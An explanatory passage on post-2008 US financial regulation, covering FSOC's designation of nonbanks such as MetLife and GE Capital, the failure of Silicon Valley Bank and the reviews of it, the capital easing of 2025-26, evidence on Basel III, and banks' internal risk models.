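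Under the distress standard, the council considers what would happen if the firm got into trouble. The standard does not clearly require the council to consider how likely that is, and the omission later caused it a lot of difficulty.

Two-thirds of the council's voting members, including the Treasury secretary, must vote to designate a firm, which means seven votes when all ten seats are filled. The firm can ask for a hearing, and if it loses, it has 30 days to sue. The council must review each designation at least once a year.

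Congress told the council to consider ten factors, including leverage, short-term funding and links to other large firms, but it set no numbers. The council chose its own in 2012. A nonbank went forward for closer study if it had at least $50 billion of assets and met one of these thresholds:

- $30 billion of credit default swaps that other firms had written on its debt
- $3.5 billion of derivative liabilities
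- $20 billion of debt
- assets of at least 15 times its equity
- short-term debt of at least 10% of its assets

Bear Stearns would have met several of them at the end of 2007, when its overnight borrowing alone reached 18% of its assets.

The council used these thresholds only to choose which firms to study. To designate one, it had to explain how the firm's distress would spread. The 2012 guidance describes three channels. In the exposure channel, the firm's lenders and trading partners lose money directly, as AIG's customers feared they would. In the asset liquidation channel, the firm sells its holdings in a hurry and pushes down prices for everyone who owns similar assets. The third channel is the loss of a critical service that no other firm can supply at a similar price and scale. The council now also considers contagion, in which investors abandon firms that merely resemble the one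 in trouble.

### Four firms and how they lost the label

The council designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, in July 2013. It added two insurers, Prudential Financial that September and MetLife in December 2014.

GE Capital had lent to businesses and consumers on a scale few banks could match, and relied heavily on commercial paper. In 2008 it needed federal guarantees for its debt. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. By the time the council lifted the designation in June 2016, GE Capital had disposed of $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025).

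The council removed AIG's designation in September 2017 and Prudential's in October 2018, after a change of administration had brought in new members. Prudential's total assets had grown since its designation, and the Congressional Research Service found that much of the evidence in the council's 66-page explanation either was blacked out or contradicted the claim that Prudential had become less dangerous. Prudential may have become safer even as it grew, or the original designation may have been a mistake, but outsiders can't tell which.

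The Federal Reserve also struggled to adapt bank rules to insurance, and it never finished the special standards it had proposed for the designated insurers. Their experience therefore provides little evidence about whether such standards would have made them safer.

### Why MetLife won in court

MetLife gave the council more than 21,000 pages of material and met its staff 12 times. The council still designated it by nine votes to one, and MetLife sued. Courts can cancel a designation only if it was "arbitrary and capricious". This test favours the government because judges ask whether officials considered the relevant factors and explained their decision, not whether they made the best one.

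In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), federal district judge Rosemary Collyer ruled for MetLife, finding that the council had abandoned its own guidance without admitting it. The council had said in 2012 that it would use a firm's leverage, funding and existing regulation to help judge how vulnerable the firm was to distress. With MetLife, it assumed distress and used those factors to judge the consequences.

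The council had also promised to look for "significant damage" to the wider economy, but it never estimated the damage. Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC's "Too-Big-to-Fail" Designation* (2016) explains that the council counted other firms' exposures to MetLife without allowing for the collateral they held. Suppose a bank has lent an insurer $10 billion against $9 billion of bonds. If the insurer fails and repays nothing, the bank loses $1 billion if it can sell the bonds at full price, or $2.8 billion if a rush of sales cuts their price by 20%. Both losses are far below the $10 billion exposure. The council argued that allowing for collateral would only make the damage from asset sales look worse, which may be true, but it had not calculated either effect.

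Collyer also faulted the council for ignoring costs. Dodd-Frank let the council consider other "risk-related factors" it deemed appropriate. Collyer held that cost was one of them, relying on a 2015 Supreme Court decision about pollution rules. MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in compliance costs could make it more likely to fail, and the council had refused to address the point.

Collyer found MetLife eligible for designation, and her ruling did not establish that the company was harmless. The council could have redone its analysis, but the government appealed instead, and the Trump administration dropped the appeal in 2018.

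Holding the council to its own published guidance is hard to object to. The ruling on costs is more debatable. The Federal Reserve writes the standards for a nonbank only after the council has designated it, so the council would have had to estimate the cost of rules that did not yet exist.

### The guidance of 2019, 2023 and 2026

The council replaced its guidance in 2019 and again in 2023, and in March 2026 it proposed returning to most of the 2019 version, each time after a change of president.

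| | 2019 | 2023 | March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the council considers designating a firm | Only if regulating activities does not deal with the risk | When designation suits the risk | Only if regulating activities does not deal with the risk |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Required | Not required | Required |
| Assessment of how likely distress is | Required | Not required | Required |
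| What counts as a threat | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial harm to the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

The proposal, FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, sets out several steps before designation. The council would look across markets for risky products and practices, then ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider individual firms only if that failed. After a preliminary review of a firm, it would identify steps that the firm or its regulators could take, and would generally expect them to remove the risk within 180 days. If they did, the council could stop considering the firm for designation.

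The 2019 guidance had also promised an off-ramp, but for firms the council had already designated. Offering one before designation could produce a result like GE Capital's without years of supervision or a lawsuit. It would also take time, which a crisis may not allow. About six months passed between the rescue of Bear Stearns and Lehman's bankruptcy. If the council recognised an emergency, it could use its emergency powers to move faster.

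Assessing how likely a firm is to get into distress could matter even more, because the assessment would feed into the cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a firm's failure would cost the rest of the economy $500 billion, and designation would halve the chance of failure at a cost of $1 billion a year. If the chance of failure is 1% a year, designation is worthwhile because it prevents expected losses of $2.5 billion a year. At 0.1%, it prevents only $250 million a year and isn't worth the cost, but nobody can measure the chance of a rare failure precisely enough to distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

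The council suggests estimating the likelihood of distress partly from market prices. But in early 2007 market prices implied little danger at large financial firms, so these estimates would probably have been lowest just when designation could have done the most good. The council concedes that the failure of such firms is unpredictable, and says it would not require distress to be reasonably likely before designating a firm. It also concedes that its approach may delay action on a threat that designation would handle better.

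The proposal was not yet final in the autumn of 2026. The council voted unanimously to publish it on 25 March, with comments due by 14 May. Staff presented the comments on 15 July, and the council said it would "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance", according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), the published account of the next meeting on 29 September, records no vote on the proposal. The 2023 guidance therefore seems to have stayed in force, though the council considers it too permissive.

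The choice of guidance has made less practical difference than readers might expect from the table. No nonbank has been under designation since Prudential's release in 2018, and the Congressional Research Service found no public record of the council starting the process for any firm since 2014. Even the officials who made designation easier in 2023 designated no firms before leaving office in January 2025.

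The agencies' inspectors general found in CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that it had not selected any company for designation. Other committees were watching for risks in the meantime, and the inspectors general suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a firm is under in-depth review.

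### Regulating firms or regulating activities

The current council's case for starting with activities is strongest when many firms do the same risky thing. If 50 lenders make the same kind of dangerous loan, designating only the largest gives the other 49 a cost advantage. Borrowers may then move to those lenders, and the risk would move with them. A rule on the loans would cover all 50, and the agencies that already supervise those lenders probably know the business better than the Federal Reserve does.

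The fund industry has a further reason to prefer this approach. A company that manages $1 trillion for its clients does not own the money, so investment losses fall mainly on the clients. Its funds can still cause trouble by selling in a panic, but extra capital at the management company would do little to prevent that. The industry's trade body, the Investment Company Institute (ICI), welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). In a later comment letter, ICI (2026) recalled that critics of the first designations, including members of both parties in Congress, had wanted more rigorous analysis and a greater role for each company's main regulator. Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, also supports the change. In *Remarks At The US Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting* (2026), he described a long-standing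 scepticism of designating nonbanks at all.

Law professors Jeremy Kress, Patricia McCoy and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *Regulating Entities and Activities* (2019) that the financial system needs regulation of both firms and activities. Some dangers come from how one firm combines its businesses. AIG sold credit default swaps and also lent out securities, investing the cash it received in mortgage securities. In September 2008, its partners in both businesses demanded cash at once. A regulator responsible for only one of those activities could have missed the combined threat. The professors add that regulating by activity is especially difficult in the United States because so many agencies share the work.

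The council can only recommend rules for activities, which also weakens the case for relying on them. It has used that formal power once, for money market funds, and the Congressional Research Service found that regulators had adopted almost no activity-based rules against systemic risk since 2019. Under the 2026 proposal, formal recommendations would need a supporting cost-benefit analysis from either the agency or the council.

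If the Financial Stability Oversight Council designates fewer firms and regulators do not adopt rules on activities, large nonbanks will face neither form of oversight. Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026) names insurers, nonbank mortgage lenders, and private equity and credit firms among the companies the council would be less able to deal with.

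Activity rules can work, though. The clearing and collateral rules for derivatives apply whichever firm makes the trade, and they have probably done more than AIG's designation to prevent another AIG. But Congress had to pass a law before regulators could write most of them, and it did so only after AIG failed. The council's approach would be more convincing if the agencies had used their existing powers since 2019.

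Designation has lasted for payment, clearing and settlement systems. The council designated eight of them in 2012 under another part of Dodd-Frank, and all eight still have that status. They kept their existing regulators and gained access to Federal Reserve services, including loans, whereas the four nonbanks got a new supervisor and little that they wanted.

### Did GE Capital become safer or just get out?

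Steven Mnuchin, who chaired the council as Treasury secretary when it released AIG and Prudential, said in 2019 that designation had "encouraged all these companies to de-risk". GE Capital is the best evidence for this. Short-term funding had made it vulnerable to a run, and it got rid of most of that funding. This made the firm safer, whereas Lehman's Repo 105 deals had only improved its reported figures for a few days at a time. Designation works as intended if firms can escape it only by becoming less dangerous.

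It is less clear how much designation caused firms to shrink. General Electric told investors in 2015 that large finance companies that relied on market borrowing could no longer earn acceptable returns. It might have sold much of its finance business anyway, although the prospect of stricter supervision gave it another reason. MetLife announced in January 2016 that it would split off much of its American retail business, citing the burden of designation. It went ahead in 2017, after a court had overturned its designation, so it must have had other reasons too.

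Firms can also escape stricter supervision without reducing their risk. In 2018 the regional bank Zions eliminated its holding company. Dodd-Frank's "Hotel California" provision would normally have kept it under the stricter standards, but the council granted its appeal. Although Zions may well have been too small to threaten the system, it held the same loans after changing its legal structure as before.

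GE Capital's loans stayed in the financial system under new owners. Wells Fargo bought several of its business-lending units, and a Canadian pension fund bought the unit that financed companies owned by private equity firms. The loans were probably safer at Wells Fargo, which could fund them partly with insured deposits and had to hold capital against them. But the purchase also made a very large bank larger. A pension fund has long-term money and is much less exposed to runs than a company that borrows from week to week.

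It was fortunate that the assets went to those buyers, and the designation rules did little to ensure it. The council's rules extend supervision to a nonbank that acquires most of a designated firm's assets, but General Electric sold to many buyers. If they had all been finance companies that relied on commercial paper, GE Capital could have met the conditions for release while much of the danger simply moved to the buyers.

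## Why were the rules loosened, and did that cause Silicon Valley Bank to fail?

GE Capital got out of stricter supervision by selling most of its business. Congress gave about two dozen regional banks an easier way out in 2018, when the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the asset threshold for Dodd-Frank's stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply the standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets.

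The case for loosening the rules was reasonable. A bank with $60 billion of assets was tiny beside JPMorgan Chase, which had more than $2.5 trillion, and most regional banks took deposits and made loans without dealing much in derivatives. Compliance also costs a small bank more in proportion to its income. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators Dodd-Frank is named after, had said the $50 billion threshold was too low. The Senate passed the act by 67 votes to 31, with support from both parties. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the act would slightly raise the chance of a large bank failing.

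In October 2019 the Federal Reserve used its discretion to issue the tailoring rule, which sorted large banks into four categories. The eight American G-SIBs in Category I kept the strictest standards, while Category IV, mostly banks with $100 billion to $250 billion of assets, got the lightest. The Federal Reserve had also raised the asset threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in July 2018. The higher threshold postponed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, by at least three years.

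### How the bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank's customers were mainly start-ups and the venture capital funds that backed them. When investors poured money into technology in 2020 and 2021, the start-ups deposited it, and the bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021. Deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank. Start-ups kept millions in their accounts to pay staff, so 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured.

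The bank put much of this money into long-dated government-backed bonds, which carried almost no risk of default but a large risk from rising interest rates. A $100 bond that pays 1.5% a year for ten years is worth only about $80 once new bonds pay 4%. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022 to fight inflation, which reduced the value of the bank's bonds. Venture funding slowed at the same time, so start-ups drew down their deposits, which had been a cheap source of funding for the bank.

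Silicon Valley Bank's managers had some warning, because the bank had breached its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 they responded to a breach by assuming that depositors would stay longer, which reduced the measured risk without changing the bonds the bank held. They also removed hedges that would have paid out as rates rose. When the bank repeatedly failed its internal test of whether it had enough cash for a crisis, they made the test's assumptions milder.

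On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of new capital. Its customers knew each other and shared investors, and within hours many decided to withdraw their money. They withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March, by the California regulator's count, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. By comparison, Washington Mutual's customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. California closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March.

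Two days later, regulators closed Signature Bank in New York, which had about $110 billion of assets. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC then invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect all deposits at both banks, including uninsured ones. The Federal Reserve also offered banks loans of up to a year against government-backed bonds at face value. A bank could borrow $100 against a $100 bond that had fallen to $80, so it did not have to sell the bond at a loss. The FDIC later charged other banks for the cost of protecting uninsured depositors. First Republic, another regional bank, still failed on 1 May.

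The 2018 act was based on the view that banks of this size seldom threaten the financial system. Less than five years later, officials treated the failure of two such banks as a threat to the system.

### Would the old rules have saved it?

The Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct in April 2023. Part of it works out which rules would have applied to the bank if Congress and the Federal Reserve had changed nothing:

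| Rule | What applied in March 2023 | What would have applied |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity Coverage Ratio | Nothing yet; a reduced version from late 2023 | The full ratio |
| Losses on bonds available for sale | Left out of capital | Counted in capital |
| Federal Reserve stress test | First test due in 2024 | A test every year from 2020 |
| Stress tests run by the bank | None after 2018 | Two a year |
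| Living will for the holding company | None | First plan due from July 2019 |

The clearest evidence is the liquidity ratio. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank would have met the reduced requirement throughout its last year but failed the full one at every month-end. Its ratio under the full requirement was 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023, when it was about $14 billion short of the required liquid assets. It would have met the full Net Stable Funding Ratio, the one-year funding rule.

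Full compliance with the liquidity ratio would not have got the bank through the run. A shortfall of $14 billion at 83% implies that the requirement was based on net outflows of roughly $80 billion over 30 days, but customers withdrew or were about to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days. Compliance might have prevented the run, because the bank would have held more cash and fewer long bonds, and would have had to publish its ratio every quarter.

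The bank's capital would also have been well above the requirement under the old rules. It would have had to subtract $1.9 billion of losses on its available-for-sale bonds, which would have cut its common equity ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%. Its much larger losses were on bonds it had classified as held to maturity, which accounting rules let a bank record at cost. Those losses came to about $15 billion before tax at the end of 2022, compared with common equity of $13.7 billion. The bank disclosed these losses in the notes to its accounts, but neither the old capital rules nor the new ones counted them.

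Annual stress tests might not have revealed the danger either. The main scenarios for 2020, 2021 and 2022, like the one for 2026, paired a recession with falling or very low interest rates, so the bank's bonds would have held or gained value. In some earlier years, including 2014, a second, milder scenario included a sharp rise in long-term rates. The 2018 act cut the required number of scenarios from three to two, and the Federal Reserve dropped the milder one. In February 2023 it added an experimental shock with higher inflation and interest rates, but only for the trading books of the largest banks. The tests that the bank would have run itself seem more likely to have revealed the danger, because it would have had to design scenarios around its own weaknesses. But its managers softened their assumptions whenever a test went badly, so they might not have designed honest scenarios.

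Even without the loosening, Silicon Valley Bank might have avoided the full liquidity ratio and the rule on bond losses. Before 2018, these applied only to banks with at least $250 billion of assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure. The bank's foreign exposure passed $10 billion in 2020, which would have brought it under both rules, but the Federal Reserve concedes that the bank might have kept its foreign business smaller to avoid them.

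The old rules would therefore have made failure less likely, mostly by forcing the bank to deal with its problems in 2021 or early 2022, when it could still have raised capital easily. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concludes that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

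### What the examiners knew

When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings (formal demands that a bank fix something), about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the April 2023 review describes supervisors who had most of the facts but were slow to act on them. The risk was neither concealed nor spread across agencies.

Examiners noticed weaknesses in how Silicon Valley Bank managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they gave only advice until they issued a formal finding in November 2022. They planned to downgrade the bank's rating for that risk, but the bank failed before they finished. In November 2021 they issued six findings on liquidity but left the liquidity rating at satisfactory, partly because they had rated the bank satisfactory that July and wondered whether it was reasonable to change the rating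 so soon. They also spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its risk management, but never delivered it. On 14 February 2023 staff told the Federal Reserve Board that the bank had significant safety problems.

The review calls this approach "too deliberative and focused on the continued accumulation of supporting evidence" and attributes it partly to policy. Staff told the reviewers that after 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though this was never a written rule. Scheduled hours of supervision at Silicon Valley Bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing fast.

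Critics accepted what the review said about managers and supervisors but disputed what it said about the law. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argues that the third cause was inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rate increases, not the 2018 reform. Rising rates did cause the shock, but every bank faced them and few failed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Letter to Federal Reserve Board on Holistic Capital Review* objects that a report blaming managers and supervisors gives no evidence for higher capital requirements.

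The critics' strongest support comes from the review itself. The bank broke a rule that did apply to it when it failed its internal liquidity test. Supervisors should have demanded an immediate remedy, but they accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational". Examiners who excused that breach might have excused others, but a published liquidity ratio of 91% would have been harder to excuse because depositors and investors would have seen it too.

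Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision since 2025, thought the 2023 review was too rushed and narrow, and commissioned another from Starling, a consulting firm. Its first findings, which she announced in September 2026, were that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, and that many believed doing nothing was safer for them personally than acting and being wrong. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that Bowman said the 2018 act's tailoring mandate had not caused supervisors' delays. According to the 2023 review, social media fuelled the withdrawals, but an analysis for Starling's review found that 96% of the social media activity about the run came after the bank's failure was inevitable.

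Starling's second report, in November, was less critical of the examiners. It found that they had taken substantial action without fixing the problem, and attributed this to divided authority between the Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). The people who had held Bowman's job, or done its work, disagreed about what powers it carried. Starling also found that these problems were long-standing and not tied to particular officials or policies, according to a Chinese news report, 中财网's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026). Two more reports are due, the last in early 2027.

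Both reviews are politically contested. Michael Barr, who led the first, wanted stricter rules, and Bowman wants lighter ones. Before Starling's review had produced anything, Campbell (2026) reported doubts about it in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Elizabeth Warren called the September findings an "embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". The Federal Reserve did not release the full report behind them.

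The two reviews contradict each other less than their sponsors do. Starling's finding is about why examiners were slow. It doesn't address whether the bank would have held more liquid assets under the old rules, and the 2023 calculations on that point still stand. The reviews do disagree about whether policy after 2018 made examiners more timid. The 2023 staff interviews are decent evidence that it did, but a habit of caution that existed before 2018 and outlasted several vice chairs would explain much of the same behaviour. Managers made the bank fragile, examiners let them, and the loosened rules removed several occasions when somebody would have had to confront the problem.

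### The easing of 2025 and 2026

Regulators have since lowered capital requirements again, this time for the largest banks as well. The leverage rule of late 2025 replaced the 5% requirement for G-SIBs with 3% plus half of each bank's surcharge, and cut the requirement for their insured bank subsidiaries from 6% to no more than 4%. It took effect on 1 April 2026.

Bowman defends this change by arguing that the leverage ratio should be a backstop. When it is stricter than the risk-weighted rules, it discourages banks from holding the safest assets, and they may stop trading US government bonds just when investors need to sell them. Barr opposed the change when the board proposed it in June 2025. He pointed out that it would cut the capital required of bank subsidiaries by around $200 billion and leave the deposit insurance fund more exposed. He also doubted that banks would use the freed capital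 to support the government bond market in a panic, since they could earn more elsewhere. The holding companies' own requirements limit how much of that capital can go to shareholders, which answers part of his objection.

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed three more changes. One would put the last parts of Basel III into American law for the largest banks. Another would lower risk weights on ordinary lending for most other banks, and the third would change the formula for the G-SIB surcharge and adjust it each year for inflation and economic growth. The Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) records the general case for them, which was that almost two decades had passed since the crisis and it was "a healthy practice to reexamine our rules". The narrow case for adjusting the surcharge is sound, because a bank that grows only as fast as the economy hasn't become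 more dangerous to it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) reports the combined effects. The Basel proposal alone would raise required capital at the largest banks by 1.6%. The 2023 version, which Barr led, would have raised it by 9% and covered more banks. The average G-SIB surcharge would fall from 2.7% to 2.3%. Together with the leverage rule and the stress-test reforms, these changes would reduce required Tier 1 capital at the largest banks by about 6%.

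The package would cut large regional banks' capital requirements by a net 5.6%, even though one part of it responds directly to Silicon Valley Bank. That part would make them count most unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds in their capital, which on its own would raise their requirements by 2.6%. This would restore a rule that Silicon Valley Bank avoided and extend it to regional banks that the old rule never covered. It would still leave out bonds held to maturity, where most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses were, and banks could respond by classifying more of their bonds as held to maturity.

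Bowman and Barr disagree mainly about how much spare capital the system needs. Capital costs banks more than borrowing does, so lower requirements may lead to more lending, but they also leave banks with less to absorb unexpected losses. A 6% cut would undo only a small part of the increase since 2008, but it would come while banks are profitable and could most easily hold more capital. On 30 November, Bowman told Congress that she expected to complete the Basel and surcharge rules shortly. The board planned to vote on 10 December 2026, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investors' newsletter that cites the official meeting notice.

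### Why rules loosen

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, predicted much of this in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He describes a "regulatory sine curve", in which regulation tightens after a crash and weakens as memories of it fade. This happens because a banking rule may cost each large bank hundreds of millions of dollars, while its benefit to each member of the public is too small and uncertain to campaign for. A crash briefly makes the public angry enough to outweigh the industry's influence. Afterwards the banks still have lobbyists and lawyers, and much of the work moves to agencies whose decisions few voters follow.

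Silicon Valley Bank fits the theory well. In 2015 its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate Banking Committee to raise the $50 billion threshold, arguing that banks like his did not pose a systemic risk. No organised group of start-ups opposed the change, although start-ups had more to lose.

Other scholars see less to regret when rules are loosened after a crisis. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that legislators who act in a crisis know little about its causes and write rules that are hard to remove later. She wants such laws to expire after a few years unless Congress renews them. Coffee replies that expiry dates would favour the industry, because the vote on renewal would come after the public had lost interest. The history of the $50 billion threshold partly supports both of them. Congress chose a round number in haste, and even one of the legislators who wrote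 Dodd-Frank came to think it was wrong. But Congress then raised the threshold to $250 billion, which was much more than was needed to correct the mistake.

Jihad Dagher, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, found the same pattern over a much longer period. In *Regulatory Cycles* (2018), he studied ten famous booms and busts since the 18th century. Governments tended to encourage the booms with looser rules, subsidised credit and lighter supervision, then tightened regulation after the bust. Rules written after one crisis did not always survive the next boom. Because he chose episodes that ended badly, his evidence shows that loosening often came before a crisis, but not how often loosening leads to one.

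Dagher's findings are a particular problem for macroprudential regulation, which requires officials to be strictest during a boom, when banks are profitable and officials' warnings sound least believable. Barr similarly warned in a July 2025 speech that regulation tends to weaken in good times.

Supervision can also weaken without a vote. Examiners spent 40% fewer hours on Silicon Valley Bank, though no law required it. Between 2016 and 2022, American banks' assets grew by 37%, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%. Bowman has since begun cutting the Board's supervision division by about 30%, while requiring examiners to report every month on any problem they were unsure whether to act on. Those reports address the hesitation that Starling found, but there will be fewer people to write them and follow them up.

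## Did regulating after the crisis work?

How much the recent loosening matters depends on what the rules had achieved. Governments wrote them only after a crisis, so a fair assessment has to weigh their benefits against the damage that crisis did.

### What the crisis cost

American output fell by nearly 5% between late 2007 and mid-2009 and did not regain its old level until 2011. That understates the loss, because the economy would normally have grown in the meantime. Economists therefore estimate what output would have been each year without the crisis, then add up the shortfalls. Nobody can observe that hypothetical output, so the totals vary widely. *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013), a review by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, reports estimates from a few trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion.

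Much of the variation comes from assumptions about how long the damage lasts. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $5.7 trillion by assuming the economy would recover fully by 2018. GAO notes that the total could exceed $13 trillion if output stays permanently below its old path.

Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum (2013), in *How Bad Was It?*, made their own estimate for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They tried three growth paths. They also allowed for the record oil prices of 2008, which might have caused a mild recession anyway. The results are in 2012 dollars:

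| Assumed path without the crisis | Loss if there would have been no recession | Loss if oil prices would have caused a mild one |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person keeps growing at 2.1% a year | $13.7 trillion | $11.7 trillion |
| Output per working-age adult keeps growing at 2% a year | $10.9 trillion | $9.0 trillion |
| Official estimate of the economy's potential, without the recession's effects | $7.7 trillion | $6.0 trillion |

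Each figure counts losses until output returns to the assumed path, around 2021, and discounts later losses by 3.5% a year. The range equals 40% to 90% of a year's output, or $50,000 to $120,000 per household. The economists consider this range conservative. It leaves out losses abroad and the harm that unemployment does beyond lost pay. With the slower recovery that professional forecasters expected, the range rises to between 65% and 165% of a year's output.

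The cost of waiting to regulate was the part of the loss that earlier rules would have prevented, and nobody knows how large that part was. If stricter rules in 2005 had reduced the loss by even a tenth, they would have saved between $600 billion and $1.4 trillion.

### Banks with more capital

The clearest benefit of the reforms is that banks now hold much more capital. The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) reports that the average common equity ratio in its sample rose from about 7% in 2011 to about 13% in 2021. The leverage ratio rose from about 3.5% to 6.5%. Banks achieved this mostly by adding capital rather than by shrinking.

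More capital also weakens the spiral of forced sales. A bank with a 3.5% leverage ratio that loses $1 has to sell about $28 of assets to restore the ratio. At 6.5% it has to sell about $14, and a bank with capital to spare may not have to sell anything.

Banks might have raised capital without new rules, since the crisis had frightened their investors. To separate the two causes, the Basel Committee compared banks by how much capital they had when their governments announced the rules. Any effect of the rules should be larger for banks that had less. For each percentage point lower a bank's capital ratio started, the ratio rose by an extra 0.18 points over the next five years, and the yearly cost of insuring the bank's debt fell by an extra 0.07 points.

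This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bank that is unusually short of capital will probably rebuild it even without new rules. Japan offers a better comparison because Basel III applied only to its internationally active banks, and those banks raised their capital ratios by more than the others did.

The evaluation found no convincing sign that the liquidity rules had made investors more confident in banks. It also found little evidence of harm. Total lending kept growing in most countries, and banks' funding became cheaper. But the Committee was judging its own rules, mostly with data that ended in 2019, after years of steady growth and low interest rates. Those data can show that banks had become stronger, but not how they would do in another crisis.

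### Are the largest banks still too big to fail?

If lenders expect a government to rescue a large bank, they will lend to it cheaply and pay little attention to its risks. The reforms were supposed to end that expectation by making it possible to close a large bank without public money. The Financial Stability Board (2021) concluded that the reforms had made banks safer and easier to close, and that the benefit to society of fewer and milder crises exceeded the cost of more expensive credit.

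An earlier draft, the Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), found, however, that the largest banks' advantage in borrowing costs had shrunk since 2012 but was still at least as big as before the crisis. That comparison may be too harsh on the reforms, because investors before 2007 underestimated risk at all kinds of banks. Governments also kept using public money to support failing banks, mostly small and medium-sized ones. So few large banks had failed that the Board had to rely on indirect evidence, such as bond prices and credit ratings.

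The economist Martin Hellwig (2021) argues in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* that the evaluation also took too narrow a view of capital. He objects that it treated capital as a way to avoid bankruptcy and discourage risk-taking, and overlooked how ample capital reduces the need to sell assets after a loss. If he is right, the evaluation undervalued the most successful part of the reforms. He also argues that the largest banks are still too big to fail.

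Credit Suisse provided a direct test in March 2023. It was a G-SIB with a common equity ratio of about 14%, roughly twice the average of 2011, but its customers had lost confidence after years of scandals and losses. Swiss officials had a plan for closing the bank by imposing losses on its bondholders. They judged the plan too risky to use during a panic and instead arranged a takeover by UBS, with central bank loans and a government guarantee. This was still a rescue, though a less generous one than many in 2008 because shareholders lost most of their money.

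### When banks measure their own risk

Capital ratios also depend on how banks measure risk. Under Basel II, the rules in force just before the crisis, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Basel III kept this system, with some corrections.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested these estimates on German loans. From 2007, German banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. Two banks could therefore lend to the same company in the same year while only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Estimates that affected the requirement were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. For a typical loan, that reduced required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

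The lower estimates were not more accurate. Loans under the new system lost at least as much money as other loans, and banks charged at least as much interest on them, which suggests the banks knew about the risk. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The error was larger on loans banks made after the new system began. Banks don't seem to have gone back and lowered their old estimates. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

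American data show a similar pattern. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) studied 15 large banks that owned shares of the same corporate loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported a lower chance of default on the same loan. The gap between their estimates and those of better-capitalized banks could change risk-weighted assets by as much as a third, although the paper's slides give a maximum of 20%.

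The interest rates weak banks set matched their reported estimates less closely than strong banks' rates did. This suggests that weak banks were probably using other information when their own money was at stake, and were not simply more optimistic.

These findings mean that some of the improvement since 2008 may not be real. Most of it probably is, because the leverage ratio, which ignores banks' models, rose in the same proportion as the risk-weighted ratio. The findings are stronger evidence against the way the reforms treated models. The Basel Committee did not agree on its 72.5% floor until 2017, ten years after German banks started using the system. Dodd-Frank had already barred American banks from using their models to go below the standard requirement.

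### Lending outside the banks

Banks can also respond to capital requirements by leaving loans to other lenders. In *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021) used unexpected details of the US version of Basel III to study large corporate loans. Banks with less capital kept smaller shares of the loans, and nonbanks took up more.

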